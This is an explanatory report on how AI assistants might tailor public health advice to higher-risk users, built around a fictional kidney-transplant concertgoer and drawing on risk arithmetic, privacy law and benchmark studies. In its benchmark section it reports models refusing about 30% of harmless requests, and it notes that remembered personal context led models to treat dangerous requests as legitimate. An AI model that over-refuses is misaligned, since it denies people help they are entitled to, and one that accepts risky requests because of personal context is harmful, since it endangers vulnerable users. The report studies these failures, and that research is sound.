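# How AI Assistants Should Adapt Public Health Advice for People at Higher Risk

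## Why general health advice can be wrong for a particular person

Public health agencies write most of their advice for whole populations. They consider how common a harm is, how much a precaution helps on average, and what it costs, then give everyone the same recommendation. This advice can be sound for the public as a whole but wrong for someone whose risk is far from average. Many people now take their health questions to AI assistants, some of which can read the user's medical records. This raises the practical question of when and how an assistant should adapt public advice to the person asking.

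Suppose a 46-year-old woman received a kidney transplant two years ago. She takes tacrolimus, mycophenolate and low-dose prednisolone, which suppress her immune system to stop it from rejecting the kidney. It is January, and influenza, COVID-19 and other respiratory viruses are circulating. She has a ticket for an indoor concert on Saturday, on the last tour of a singer she has followed since school, and she asks her assistant whether she should go. The health agency where she lives advises the public to keep vaccinations up to date, stay at home when ill and otherwise carry on as normal. She feels well, so an assistant that repeats this advice will in effect tell her to go.

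The woman, the agency and the concert are fictional, and so are all the numbers attached to them. Suppose that anyone in the hall has a 1% chance of catching a respiratory virus that evening. For a typical concertgoer, an infection leads to a hospital stay in 0.5% of cases. For the transplant recipient the figure is 10%. Multiplying the two steps gives each person's absolute risk, the chance that an event happens to a person in a stated time or situation:

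- typical concertgoer: 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000
- transplant recipient: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Relative risk is one group's absolute risk divided by another's, here 0.001 / 0.00005 = 20. Both the relative and absolute figures are correct, but "twenty times the risk" sounds like a reason to stay at home, while "one chance in a thousand" may sound like a reason to go. She needs the absolute risk to decide about Saturday, because the relative risk doesn't show how much virus is circulating. If infections became ten times rarer, her absolute risk would fall to 1 in 10,000, but the relative risk would still be 20.

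### How one recommendation comes to cover everyone

An agency considering whether to advise everybody to avoid indoor events would start with the averages, but it would also have to consider many other factors. Many guideline bodies, including the World Health Organization, use a method called GRADE to consider the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, what people value, cost, fairness, and whether the measure is acceptable and feasible. A precaution that works in a trial is of little use if most people cannot afford it or will drop it after a week.

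General health advice also has to be simple enough to remember, so it leaves out information. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization advised people to keep at least one metre apart, the British government two metres and the American authorities six feet. The chance of infection falls gradually with distance, but each body picked a single number because that is easier for people to follow.

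*Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, a 1985 paper by the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is the classic account of the strengths and weaknesses of general health advice. Rose separated two questions that doctors tend to confuse: why a particular person has high blood pressure, and why high blood pressure is common in one population and rare in another. He compared middle-aged civil servants in London with nomads in Kenya and pointed out that the whole range of readings was higher in London. Explaining why one civil servant had a higher reading than his colleague would not explain that gap, because whatever had raised readings across the office affected both men.

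The two questions lead to two prevention strategies. A high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and protects them. A population strategy tries to lower everybody's risk a little. Rose argued that the population strategy often prevents more disease, because a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Suppose there are a million concert attendances over a season, 1% of them by people as vulnerable as the transplant recipient. At the risks given in the concert example, those 10,000 attendances would lead to about 10 hospital stays, and the other 990,000 would lead to about 50. About five in six hospital stays would therefore come from the low-risk group.

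The drawback of the population strategy is that a measure that does a great deal for the community may offer little to each person who takes part. Rose called this the prevention paradox. Using data from the long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, he estimated that if men changed their diet enough to lower their cholesterol by 10%, about one in 50 could expect to avoid a heart attack. The other 49 would keep to the diet for decades without that benefit.

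Rose was writing about benefits too small for most individuals to notice, which is a weaker claim than that the advice is bad for them. Advice can be bad for some people because their risk is far from the average. A precaution can mean spending money, making an effort or missing an evening out, and it is worth taking only above some level of risk. An agency bases its advice on whether most people are above that level. Someone with a twentieth of the average risk may therefore give up something for almost nothing, while someone with twenty times the average risk may get far too little protection from advice that is right for her neighbours. In the fictional season, telling a million people to stay at home would prevent about 60 hospital stays. An agency could reasonably decide against it, but that decision would be little help in judging whether one transplant recipient should stay at home.

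Rose also saw weaknesses in the high-risk strategy, including the trouble and expense of finding the people at high risk. An assistant with access to a medication list reduces this problem, since it can identify a transplant recipient with very little trouble or expense. But this doesn't resolve the paradox, because if assistants truthfully told every low-risk user that a precaution would do little for them personally, the community could lose a benefit that existed only because nearly everyone took part.

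### Who is at higher risk

A person is immunocompromised when disease or medical treatment has weakened the immune system. The usual lists include people who have had an organ or stem cell transplant, are having chemotherapy, have a blood cancer, were born with certain immune disorders, have advanced or untreated HIV, or take high-dose steroids or some of the newer drugs for autoimmune disease.

The label "immunocompromised" is too broad to be a good basis for advice about a concert. A person with HIV whose treatment works and whose immune cell count is normal may fight off a cold much as anyone else does, but a patient in the first months after a stem cell transplant has few working defences and can die from an ordinary respiratory virus. One person's immunity can also change over time. Doctors generally suppress the immune system most heavily just after a kidney transplant and again if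 the body starts to reject the organ, so the concertgoer, two years after her transplant, is probably in less danger than she was in her second month. However, her drugs also weaken her response to vaccines, so being up to date with vaccinations protects her less than it protects someone with a healthy immune system.

Pregnant women, the very old, and people with chronic lung or kidney disease are also at higher risk, for other reasons, and each group is at higher risk of particular harms. Soft cheese made from unpasteurised milk is especially dangerous in pregnancy because of listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. The cheese poses no special danger to a young man with asthma, but wildfire smoke may put him in hospital. A higher-risk user is therefore someone for whom the harm that a piece of guidance addresses is more likely or more severe than for the average person, and an assistant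 has to judge whether a user is at higher risk separately for each hazard.

### Stricter, looser and different in kind

Advice for such a user can be stricter than the guidance for the public. The concertgoer might wear a close-fitting respirator mask for the whole evening, sit away from the crowd, or give the ticket to a friend, although the agency doesn't ask healthy people to do any of these things.

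The right advice for a particular person can also be less restrictive than the general advice. People in rich countries are generally advised to limit fat and sugar, but a frail man of 85 who is losing weight without trying usually needs more calories from whatever he will eat. An assistant that steers him towards skimmed milk is harming him. Restrictions also harm the transplant recipient, who has already spent two winters turning down invitations. An assistant that ignores what she loses by declining them will protect her from viruses but leave her isolated.

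Sometimes a person at higher risk needs different advice, not just a stricter or looser version of the general advice. Health agencies commonly urge people at high risk who catch COVID-19 to seek antiviral treatment quickly. But the best-known antiviral, Paxlovid, contains ritonavir, which slows the breakdown of tacrolimus in the body and can raise it to toxic levels. A transplant patient who takes tacrolimus needs to agree on a plan with her transplant team before she is exposed, covering which antiviral she would take and who would adjust her other drugs. An assistant built simply to be "more careful" with vulnerable users might press her to get Paxlovid as fast as possible. Official guidance already contains some exceptions like this, often further down the page than the main recommendation.

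### What assistants can read, and who uses them

Until recently, a general-purpose chatbot had information about a user's transplant only if the user mentioned it. In 2026, several large companies gave their assistants access to medical records. In January, Amazon gave members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, an assistant that draws on their full records, lab results and current medications. In March, it began extending the assistant to its main website and shopping app, where the assistant can read records with the customer's permission and can also view relevant purchases, such as blood pressure monitors. In Amazon's own example, which is close to the concert case, a patient with asthma develops a cough during flu season, and the assistant uses the diagnosis, medications and past flare-ups to choose its follow-up questions. Anthropic announced in January that US subscribers to the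 paid Pro and Max plans of its assistant, Claude, could connect lab results, health records and health data from their phones.

*Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) announced in March a waiting list for a Microsoft service that combines data from wearable devices, lab tests and hospital records. The service is now in preview for American adults with a personal Microsoft 365 subscription, and it can import records from more than 50,000 US provider organisations, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Health*. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, compared these products with Verily Me, from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, and found that only Verily Me has licensed clinicians review the user's records and make recommendations. Apple may follow with its own product. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch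 conversational health AI study and app*, reported in November that Apple and a clinical AI company had begun to study what makes consumers trust AI health answers and how good those answers are.

OpenAI's service has the largest reported use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company repeated that figure in June in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), then gave more than 300 million five weeks later in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), so it is hard to say when the growth took place. Microsoft counts questions rather than people, and reports well over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products. Those products include the search engine Bing, according to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, so many of the questions may be ordinary web searches.

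Most of these conversations probably look nothing like the concert question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept one per user, and looked for people asking what they personally should do, as in "Should I…?" About 6% of the remaining conversations qualified, and 27% of those concerned health and wellness, the largest share of any topic. That is about 10,000 conversations, or between 1% and 2% of the users in the sample.

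Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose. The share was 44% among people under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 and over. The age group most at risk from respiratory infections is therefore the least likely to use chatbots for health, although one in six is still many people. Among those who used chatbots for health, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information, and 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Some have good reason to hesitate, because the US medical privacy law does not apply to companies that design chatbots, as Perrone (2026) noted in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot for health*.

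Even a user who has connected all her health data may get advice meant for the general public, depending on where she asks her question. Few people would open a health app to ask about going to a concert. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January, it kept the service separate for privacy, so conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT could not use the records stored there. It then found that people who could use the service still had over 70% of their conversations about health in ordinary chats. The version it released to American adults in July, including those on the free plan, can use connected records in any conversation. OpenAI's examples include everyday requests, such as accounting for a dietary restriction when choosing a restaurant. Copilot Health still keeps its data separate from the rest of Copilot, so the concert question would presumably get an answer in an ordinary Copilot chat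 that ignored the transplant. In ChatGPT, the user must by default approve each use of her records, and OpenAI warns that they may be incomplete or out of date and may, for example, still list a medication she has stopped taking.

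## How an assistant learns that a user is at higher risk

An assistant can adjust its advice for a concertgoer who has had a transplant only if it knows about the transplant. She may mention it, or the assistant may ask. The assistant may also find it in a stored memory or medical record, or guess it from something she bought or asked about last month. All four routes are unreliable because people leave things out, assistants seldom ask, records go out of date or belong to someone else, and many guesses are wrong.

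### How much the missing facts matter

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of advice given without knowing the user's circumstances. The researchers put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions were based on Reddit posts and contained no personal details. One was how to tell whether drinking is becoming a problem if it feels normal. They covered eight themes, with six questions on each. The four health themes were diet, stress, risky habits and caring for family. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance then invented clients at low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme. Each profile had 14 entries, such as age, income, health and social network. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as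 a chronic illness, debts and nobody to turn to.

A judge rated the same answers for safety on a seven-point scale, with and without seeing the user's profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With one, they scored 5 to 6 for users at low vulnerability and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those at high vulnerability. For users at medium vulnerability, scores fell to about 4 for health answers but hardly changed for financial ones. The drop for highly vulnerable users appeared in all three models.

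The judge was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not validate its ratings against human experts. The instructions also let the judge, when it had a profile, score a highly vulnerable user one point lower than the rating rules implied, and a user with strong resources one point higher. As much as half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. A drop is believable, but its size is much less certain.

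*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) later found a similar pattern in real conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user's earlier chats had revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances. A different model scored these conversations with and without that history, using the scoring rules from Kempermann and colleagues. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the history were rated high-risk with it. Scores changed most for fitness coaching, because heavy lifting that is harmless for most people is dangerous for someone recovering from surgery.

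A one-point penalty for vulnerable users could move some borderline scores across the threshold here too. But it can't explain why 12.5% to 14.9% of conversations, depending on the country, lost three or more points, or why 11% of conversations with a perfect score fell into the high-risk band. These scores are still a model's estimates of risk, and nobody followed the users to see who came to harm.

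### When the user says so

The simplest case is a user who types, "I had a kidney transplant two years ago. Should I go to this concert?" But people often don't know which facts matter. The same user might leave out the transplant because a question about a concert doesn't sound medical, and two years on she may think of herself as a healthy person who takes tablets.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from Oxford, shows how much information goes missing when people consult a chatbot. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. The 1,298 British participants had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control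 group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites. Each group supplied 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

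The researchers read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. These participants had a written account of the case, including the medical history, and still left out details. One seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the chatbot.

Missing information was only part of the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below their average with the full text. Some of that gap came from models misinterpreting what users wrote. More was lost afterwards, when users left correct suggestions out of their final answers. Full disclosure would therefore have prevented less than half of the total loss. The models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, but better models still can't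 use information that users leave out.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested how much it would help if users volunteered more, by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Adding the facts that professionals thought most relevant made no significant difference compared with adding those that ordinary chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. For the health themes, the two groups' top-five lists had 4.5 facts in common on average, whereas two random picks of five from 14 would share about 1.8.

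These people were ranking items on a list that included "health status", so their answers don't necessarily show that people know what to mention without a prompt. The participants in the Oxford trial had no such list. Prompting people to think about their health may be most of what they need, and an assistant can do that by asking.

### When the assistant asks

Doctors learn to take a history because patients may not know what is relevant. Chatbots have mostly skipped this step. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about photographs, with the user's profile hidden. For example, someone with an undisclosed nut allergy might ask about a plate of baklava. Across 5,181 such scenarios, the models answered without first asking for more information 86% to 99% of the time, and those built to reason at length were no more likely to ask. Without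 the profile, no model scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, introduced a benchmark, PENGUIN, and a method for asking users about themselves, RAISE. PENGUIN contains 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, each with up to ten facts about the user. Six models answered every question with and without those facts, and their average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5 when they had them. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on a sample of 350 cases, so this result is better supported than the one from Kempermann and colleagues.

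However, the score is an unweighted average of three ratings: sensitivity to risk, emotional empathy, and fit with the user's circumstances. A warmer answer therefore scores higher even if it is no safer, and an answer written without the profile can hardly score well on fit. The effect shows in a test that gave the models only one fact about the user at a time. Knowing the user's emotional state raised the average from 3.12 to 3.90, while knowing their physical health raised it to 3.50, less than marital status did. An assistant tuned on these scores might ask the transplant recipient about her feelings and marital status before asking about her kidney.

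RAISE does most of its work before any user arrives. It takes a sample question and searches for the best order in which to ask for facts:

1. It starts with nothing known about the user and picks a fact to reveal. The pick is whichever fact has the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average safety score so far of answers written with that fact added. P is a smaller model's guess at how useful the fact will be. N counts the tries across all the facts still available, n counts the tries of this one, and c is a constant.
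2. It adds further facts up to a fixed limit, has a model write an answer, and scores the answer.
3. It credits that score to every choice along the way and starts again.
4. After many rounds, it stores the best order alongside the sample question.

The formula balances Q, which is large for facts that have already worked well, against the rest of the expression, which is large for promising facts the program has rarely tried. Computer scientists call this approach Monte Carlo tree search.

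When a user asks a question, RAISE finds the stored questions closest to it in meaning and asks the user for facts one at a time, using their order as a guide. After each reply, it prompts the model to judge whether it has enough information to answer safely. If so, the model answers; otherwise, RAISE asks for the next fact. Users were asked 2.7 questions on average.

The average score across the six models rose from 2.86 to 3.56 with the "do I know enough?" check alone, and to 3.77 when the planned order was added. So about three-quarters of the gain came from letting the model ask questions before answering. However, the model still decides when to stop asking. A model that doesn't connect a crowded hall with the risk to someone with immune suppression will conclude that it knows enough and tell the woman to go to the show.

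The experiment also used profiles instead of real users, and a profile always supplies a true answer. When Bean and colleagues had a model play their participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans did. RAISE would probably help real users less than its test suggests.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) found that people with a health question of their own often welcomed questions from a chatbot, even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, 130 people used an ordinary Gemini chatbot and one trained to ask for context, in random order. They rated the one that asked for context as more helpful, better tailored and more efficient. It showed its best answer so far in a side panel while it continued to ask questions, which seems a good way to avoid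 withholding an answer until the end. The study measured what people liked, so it provides little evidence about whether the advice was better. Participants had also set aside time for a health concern, and someone asking about a concert may be less patient.

### When it remembers or reads a record

A stored fact saves the user from repeating herself, but it can become outdated. Suppose the assistant has noted that the concertgoer is stable on low-dose prednisolone. In December she mentions that her hospital has put her on steroid infusions because her body has started to reject her transplanted kidney. She doesn't say that the old note is wrong, but she is now in much more danger from a virus. An outdated fact can also make the assistant overestimate risk, as when a woman who was pregnant in 2024 still gets warnings about soft cheese.

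An accurate list of current medications can miss a reason that a user is at higher risk. Rituximab, a drug for some blood cancers and autoimmune diseases, can weaken the immune system for months after the last infusion, when the list may no longer include it.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice such changes. They wrote 400 cases in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it, and buried both in a long chat history. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the test questions right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Much depended on how the question was put. In cases like the broken leg, where a change in one fact overturns a different one, Gemini scored:

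- 69% when asked outright whether the old fact still held
- 55% on an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change
- 14% when the user's own question took the old fact for granted

The 14% is the worrying figure for health advice. If a patient asks "since I'm only on a low dose, is the concert all right?", the assistant may accept the outdated premise that the dose is still low. These cases covered everyday life, not just medicine, and stronger models have appeared since the spring.

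Software can help by filing each fact under a label, such as "steroid dose", so that a new value replaces the old one. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested this on invented facts about people and projects. Without labels, 70.3% of the prompts that reached the model contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one, compared with none of 1,200 prompts when the labels were correct. Assigning the labels is the hard part. On a public set of more natural conversations, the programs linked a revision to the fact it revised at most 6.2% of the time. Labels that are too broad can also delete true facts. If the label were just "steroid", a new inhaler for hay-fever season could replace the record of a transplant patient's tablets.

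A stored fact may also be about someone other than the user. In the same experiment, 223 requests used a first name that could refer to more than one person, and in 145 of them the prompt included a fact about the wrong person. Families share names, tablets and logins. If the concertgoer manages her father's prescriptions from her account, her profile may list his blood thinner. If her husband asks about the concert from that account, he may get advice meant for a transplant patient.

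The closest experiment on shared memory concerns account logins, so it is only an analogy for health records. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that models seldom misused another person's login when the user's own was also stored. Misuse occurred mainly when the memory held only someone else's login and described it as the user's. Naming the owner in the record prevented most misuse, but naming the wrong owner brought much of it back. This suggests that in a family health account, a member with no records of their own is the most exposed to a mix-up. Recording the person's name with every diagnosis is a simple precaution.

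### When it guesses

Shopping and past questions can hint at risks missing from any record, but these hints are less reliable than they seem. In the donated ChatGPT histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that only 46% to 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. They also found that in Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil, women asked on behalf of a dependent far more often than men did. An assistant that treats every health question as evidence about the user's own health will therefore build false profiles, and will do so more often for mothers.

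The medicines a user mentions can also be ambiguous. A question about tacrolimus may come from a transplant recipient, but doctors also prescribe it as an ointment for eczema. Tacrolimus, mycophenolate and prednisolone together are a much stronger sign of a transplant. Even then, the person asking may be the patient's daughter, a nurse or a pharmacy student.

The problem is worse for rare conditions. If one user in 1,000 has had a transplant, a million users include 1,000 recipients. If half of them buy a certain mix of masks, hand gel and thermometers, and only 2% of everyone else does, 500 recipients and 19,980 other people would fit the pattern. Only about one in 41 of the people who fit it would have had a transplant, even though recipients are 25 times as likely to fit it.

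A guess that a user is at higher risk is still a good reason to ask. A user who was wrongly flagged can answer "Do you take anything that weakens your immune system?" in a few seconds. If the assistant silently changes its advice instead, she could miss a concert unnecessarily, with no chance to correct the mistake. The assistant should ask tactfully, because the question can reveal its guess to anyone else who sees the screen, and some people resent being thought fragile.

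### When it has the fact and ignores it

Knowing that a user is at higher risk doesn't guarantee better advice. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents U-SafeBench, a benchmark that gives the model the user's profile, so the user doesn't have to disclose the risk. It includes requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for that user, such as a pregnant woman's order for beer. The 18 models tested recognised the danger and refused in 18.6% of these cases on average, and in 10.3% of those involving physical health. They did especially badly as shopping agents. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the dangerous requests, but also about 30% of the harmless ones.

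The models did somewhat better when prompted to first list what the particular user should avoid, then answer with that list in view. Average safety across the 15 general-purpose models rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 83.5%. These models are old, and refusal is a crude measure of safety. An assistant that declined to discuss the concert would get a perfect score without helping the woman who has a ticket.

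The weakness seems to persist in ordinary use. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined from the ChatGPT histories, the user had usually already mentioned the relevant ulcer, operation or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but added no warning or referral.

More context can even make an answer less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how harmless memories can lead a model to treat a dangerous request as legitimate. For example, a model that remembers a user's nursing career could take a question about overdoses as professional. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and mention the transplant too often. *PReMind* (2026), a benchmark from November for assistants that combine images with personal memory, includes safe requests as well as hazards, so needless warnings count against a model.

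### What one more question is worth

A question is worth asking when a likely answer would change the advice, but questions take time. In the fictional concert season, highly vulnerable people made 10,000 of the million attendances and had about 10 hospital stays. Suppose an assistant asked everyone one question before each concert, identified every highly vulnerable person this way, and halved their risk with its advice. Its million questions would prevent five hospital stays, or one for every 200,000 questions. At five seconds a question, the public would spend about 280 hours answering for each hospital stay avoided.

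People could reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile, but an assistant can improve it a great deal by remembering the answer. If each person went to ten concerts, the time spent would fall to about 28 hours. Follow-up questions take even less time because only people who say yes need to answer them. Three more questions about the drugs, the date of the transplant and any recent rejection would add 3% to the total. So it makes sense to ask everyone one broad question and save the detailed ones for the few who say yes.

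For many users, the loss of privacy is a greater burden than the time it takes to answer an assistant's questions. Wu and colleagues assume that every fact is equally burdensome to obtain, and name this as a limitation. Telling a technology company about a history of self-harm or an HIV diagnosis is harder than giving one's age. Memory saves users from answering again, but it also reduces their privacy because the company keeps the answer. The company may then have some legal responsibility to act on what it knows.

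Roy Chowdhury and Garimella propose profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control. Expiry dates would also help with outdated facts. A transplant should stay on file permanently, but a steroid dose might need checking every few months. The assistant could also store less. To advise her about the concert, it needs to know roughly how weak her immune system is and which of her drugs might interact with an antiviral, but it doesn't need her full hospital record.

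### Which privacy rules apply

In the United States, legal protection for health data depends on who holds it. The federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, binds insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle records for them. When a patient has her hospital send her records to an app she chose, HIPAA generally doesn't cover the app's copy. An assistant that a clinic provides to its patients may look the same on a phone, but HIPAA usually covers the data it holds because the clinic is a healthcare provider.

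Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, though mostly after the harm has occurred. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users about data breaches, including when the company itself shared the data without permission. In 2023 the commission used the rule against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had passed users' health information to advertisers, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

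Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than a requested service needs, and separate consent before sharing it. Residents can demand that their data be deleted and can sue. The act expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, so a guess about someone's health based on masks and hand gel can count.

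European protection of health data depends more on the kind of data than on who holds it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and the obvious one for a consumer assistant is the user's explicit consent. Users can also have wrong data corrected, so the concertgoer has a legal remedy if an assistant keeps an outdated steroid dose or records her father's blood thinner as hers. In October 2024 the EU's highest court ruled on a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. It held that a customer's order for such medicines is health data even if they need no prescription, and even if the customer may be buying them for someone else.

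## Applying the exceptions that official guidance already contains

Health agencies publish separate advice for many groups at higher risk. An assistant that knows a user has had a transplant can often look up a rule specialists have already worked out instead of making its own judgement. The right rule can depend on a drug dose, a country or the month in which someone asks, so finding it takes care.

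### Respiratory viruses

Since 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has advised the public to keep up with vaccinations, wash their hands, let in fresh air and stay at home when ill. It presents masks and physical distance as optional additional measures. It also has notes for people with weakened immune systems, who have more to gain from these measures and may stay infectious longer after an illness. An assistant that suggests a mask to the concertgoer would therefore be applying existing advice.

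CDC's vaccine advice is more exact. Its *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination Guidance for People Who Are Not Immunocompromised* (2026), dated 23 September, recommends this season's vaccine for all adults and for children with a moderately or severely weakened immune system. It leaves the decision about other children to parents and clinicians. Despite its title, the page contains a rule for immunocompromised children, which an assistant could miss if it chose pages by title.

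Immunocompromised adults can have more doses than other adults. *IC guide to seasonal vaccinations* (Rivers, 2026) recommends one dose every year, based mainly on guidance from the Infectious Diseases Society of America, a professional body for doctors. A second dose at least two months later is likely to make the protection last longer. Patients don't need documents to show that they qualify. Suppose the concertgoer lived in the United States and had her vaccine in September. She would be up to date by the standard for the general public, but by January she could have had another dose. Getting it this week would do little to protect her by Saturday, because a vaccine takes about two weeks to work fully.

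According to Rivers, IDSA's committee found that the vaccines prevent about 37% to 46% of hospital stays and 61% of deaths among people who are elderly or immunocompromised. The committee thought these estimates were probably too high because the studies followed people only briefly. A vaccinated transplant recipient therefore still has more than half her unvaccinated risk of a hospital stay, so she may still want to wear a mask.

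### Listeria

Listeria can grow in a refrigerator, and food that carries it may look and smell normal. Healthy people who eat it rarely become seriously ill, but Listeria is dangerous in pregnancy and can cause blood infections or meningitis in older people and those with weak immune systems. US agencies advise all three groups to avoid unpasteurised milk, soft cheese made from it, refrigerated pâté and cold-smoked fish, and to heat sliced deli meat until it steams.

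Because heat kills the bacterium, the advice often depends on how the food is prepared. The transplant recipient can eat a steaming hot ham toastie at the concert but should avoid a cold ham sandwich. An assistant that shortens this to "avoid ham" makes the rule needlessly strict.

Official advice for the same higher-risk group can also differ between countries. Britain's National Health Service tells pregnant women to avoid brie, even if it is made from pasteurised milk, unless they cook it until it is steaming hot. US advice on brie is mainly about unpasteurised milk.

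### Live vaccines

A live vaccine contains a weakened germ that can still multiply. This usually produces strong immunity in a healthy person, but the germ can cause serious illness in someone whose immune system can't control it. The vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, chickenpox and yellow fever are live, and so is the nasal spray flu vaccine. The flu injection is not live, so "Get your flu vaccine" is good advice for a transplant recipient as long as she has the injection.

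Whether a live vaccine is safe depends partly on the degree of immune suppression. US guidance generally allows the measles vaccine for an adult with HIV whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, has stayed at 200 or more per microlitre for six months. It rules the vaccine out below that level. Doctors also consider live vaccines unsafe for someone who takes 20 mg or more of the steroid prednisone a day for at least two weeks. The concertgoer's low dose of prednisolone would not rule out live vaccines by itself, but her tacrolimus and mycophenolate do.

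The rules can also reverse. Until 2017, the only shingles vaccine available in the United States was live, so transplant recipients had to avoid it. The newer vaccine is not live, and in 2021 federal advisers recommended it for adults aged 19 and older with weakened immune systems. An assistant that relied on the old rule would steer the concertgoer away from a vaccine that specialists now recommend for her.

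A transplant recipient's restrictions don't automatically apply to her family. Doctors generally want her relatives to have the measles vaccine because it makes them less likely to bring measles home. If an assistant confused her record with her husband's and told him to avoid the vaccine, the mistake would put her at greater risk.

### Looking up the rule

Suppose the concertgoer asks whether she should have a flu vaccine. An assistant could work through the question as follows:

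1. **Identify the condition and its degree.** She has a transplanted kidney and takes three drugs that suppress her immune system. The assistant should check whether her treatment has changed recently.
2. **Find the matching rule.** The rule for the public is a yearly flu vaccine. The rule for transplant recipients is a yearly flu vaccine by injection.
3. **Check the date and country.** The rule should be the current one for the place where she lives, and the vaccine should be this season's.
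4. **Check for conflicts with her other conditions and medicines.** Recent treatment for rejection, for example, could make the vaccine less effective, so her transplant team might want to choose the timing.
5. **Tell her which rule it applied.** The assistant might reply, "The advice for transplant recipients is to have the flu injection and avoid the nasal spray. I used your national health agency's page from September."

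The fourth step can be the hardest, because two sound pieces of advice may conflict. The frail man of 85 who is losing weight needs calories, and pâté and soft cheese may be among the few foods he still enjoys, but listeria advice for older people warns against some of these foods. A hard, full-fat cheese would satisfy both pieces of advice, but an assistant would have to consider them together to suggest it.

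An assistant that got each of the first four steps right 95% of the time would get all four right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81), assuming its errors were independent. The fifth step gives the user a chance to catch the remaining errors. Someone who reads "because your transplant was within the last year" can reply that it was two years ago. When no rule fits, the assistant has to decide for itself whether to depart from the general advice.

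### How well models apply the rules

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest test, which covered 13 models and 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. Of these questions, 1,340 were in English, 296 in Chinese and 250 in Spanish. The researchers had checked the correct answers against official guidance and journal papers. They gave the models no guidelines to consult, so the test measured how well the models could answer from their training alone.

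Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese, and the two best models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 90% overall. The models were best at correcting myths, at 93.0%. On dosing and recommendations, which made up 42% of the questions, they averaged 82.5%. The researchers also classified a sample of 150 wrong answers. The main types were:

- a broad statement that ignored the rule for the particular vaccine: 74
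- the wrong interval between doses: 19
- a missed reason to avoid the vaccine: 15
- the wrong age group: 14
- confusion between types of vaccine: 8

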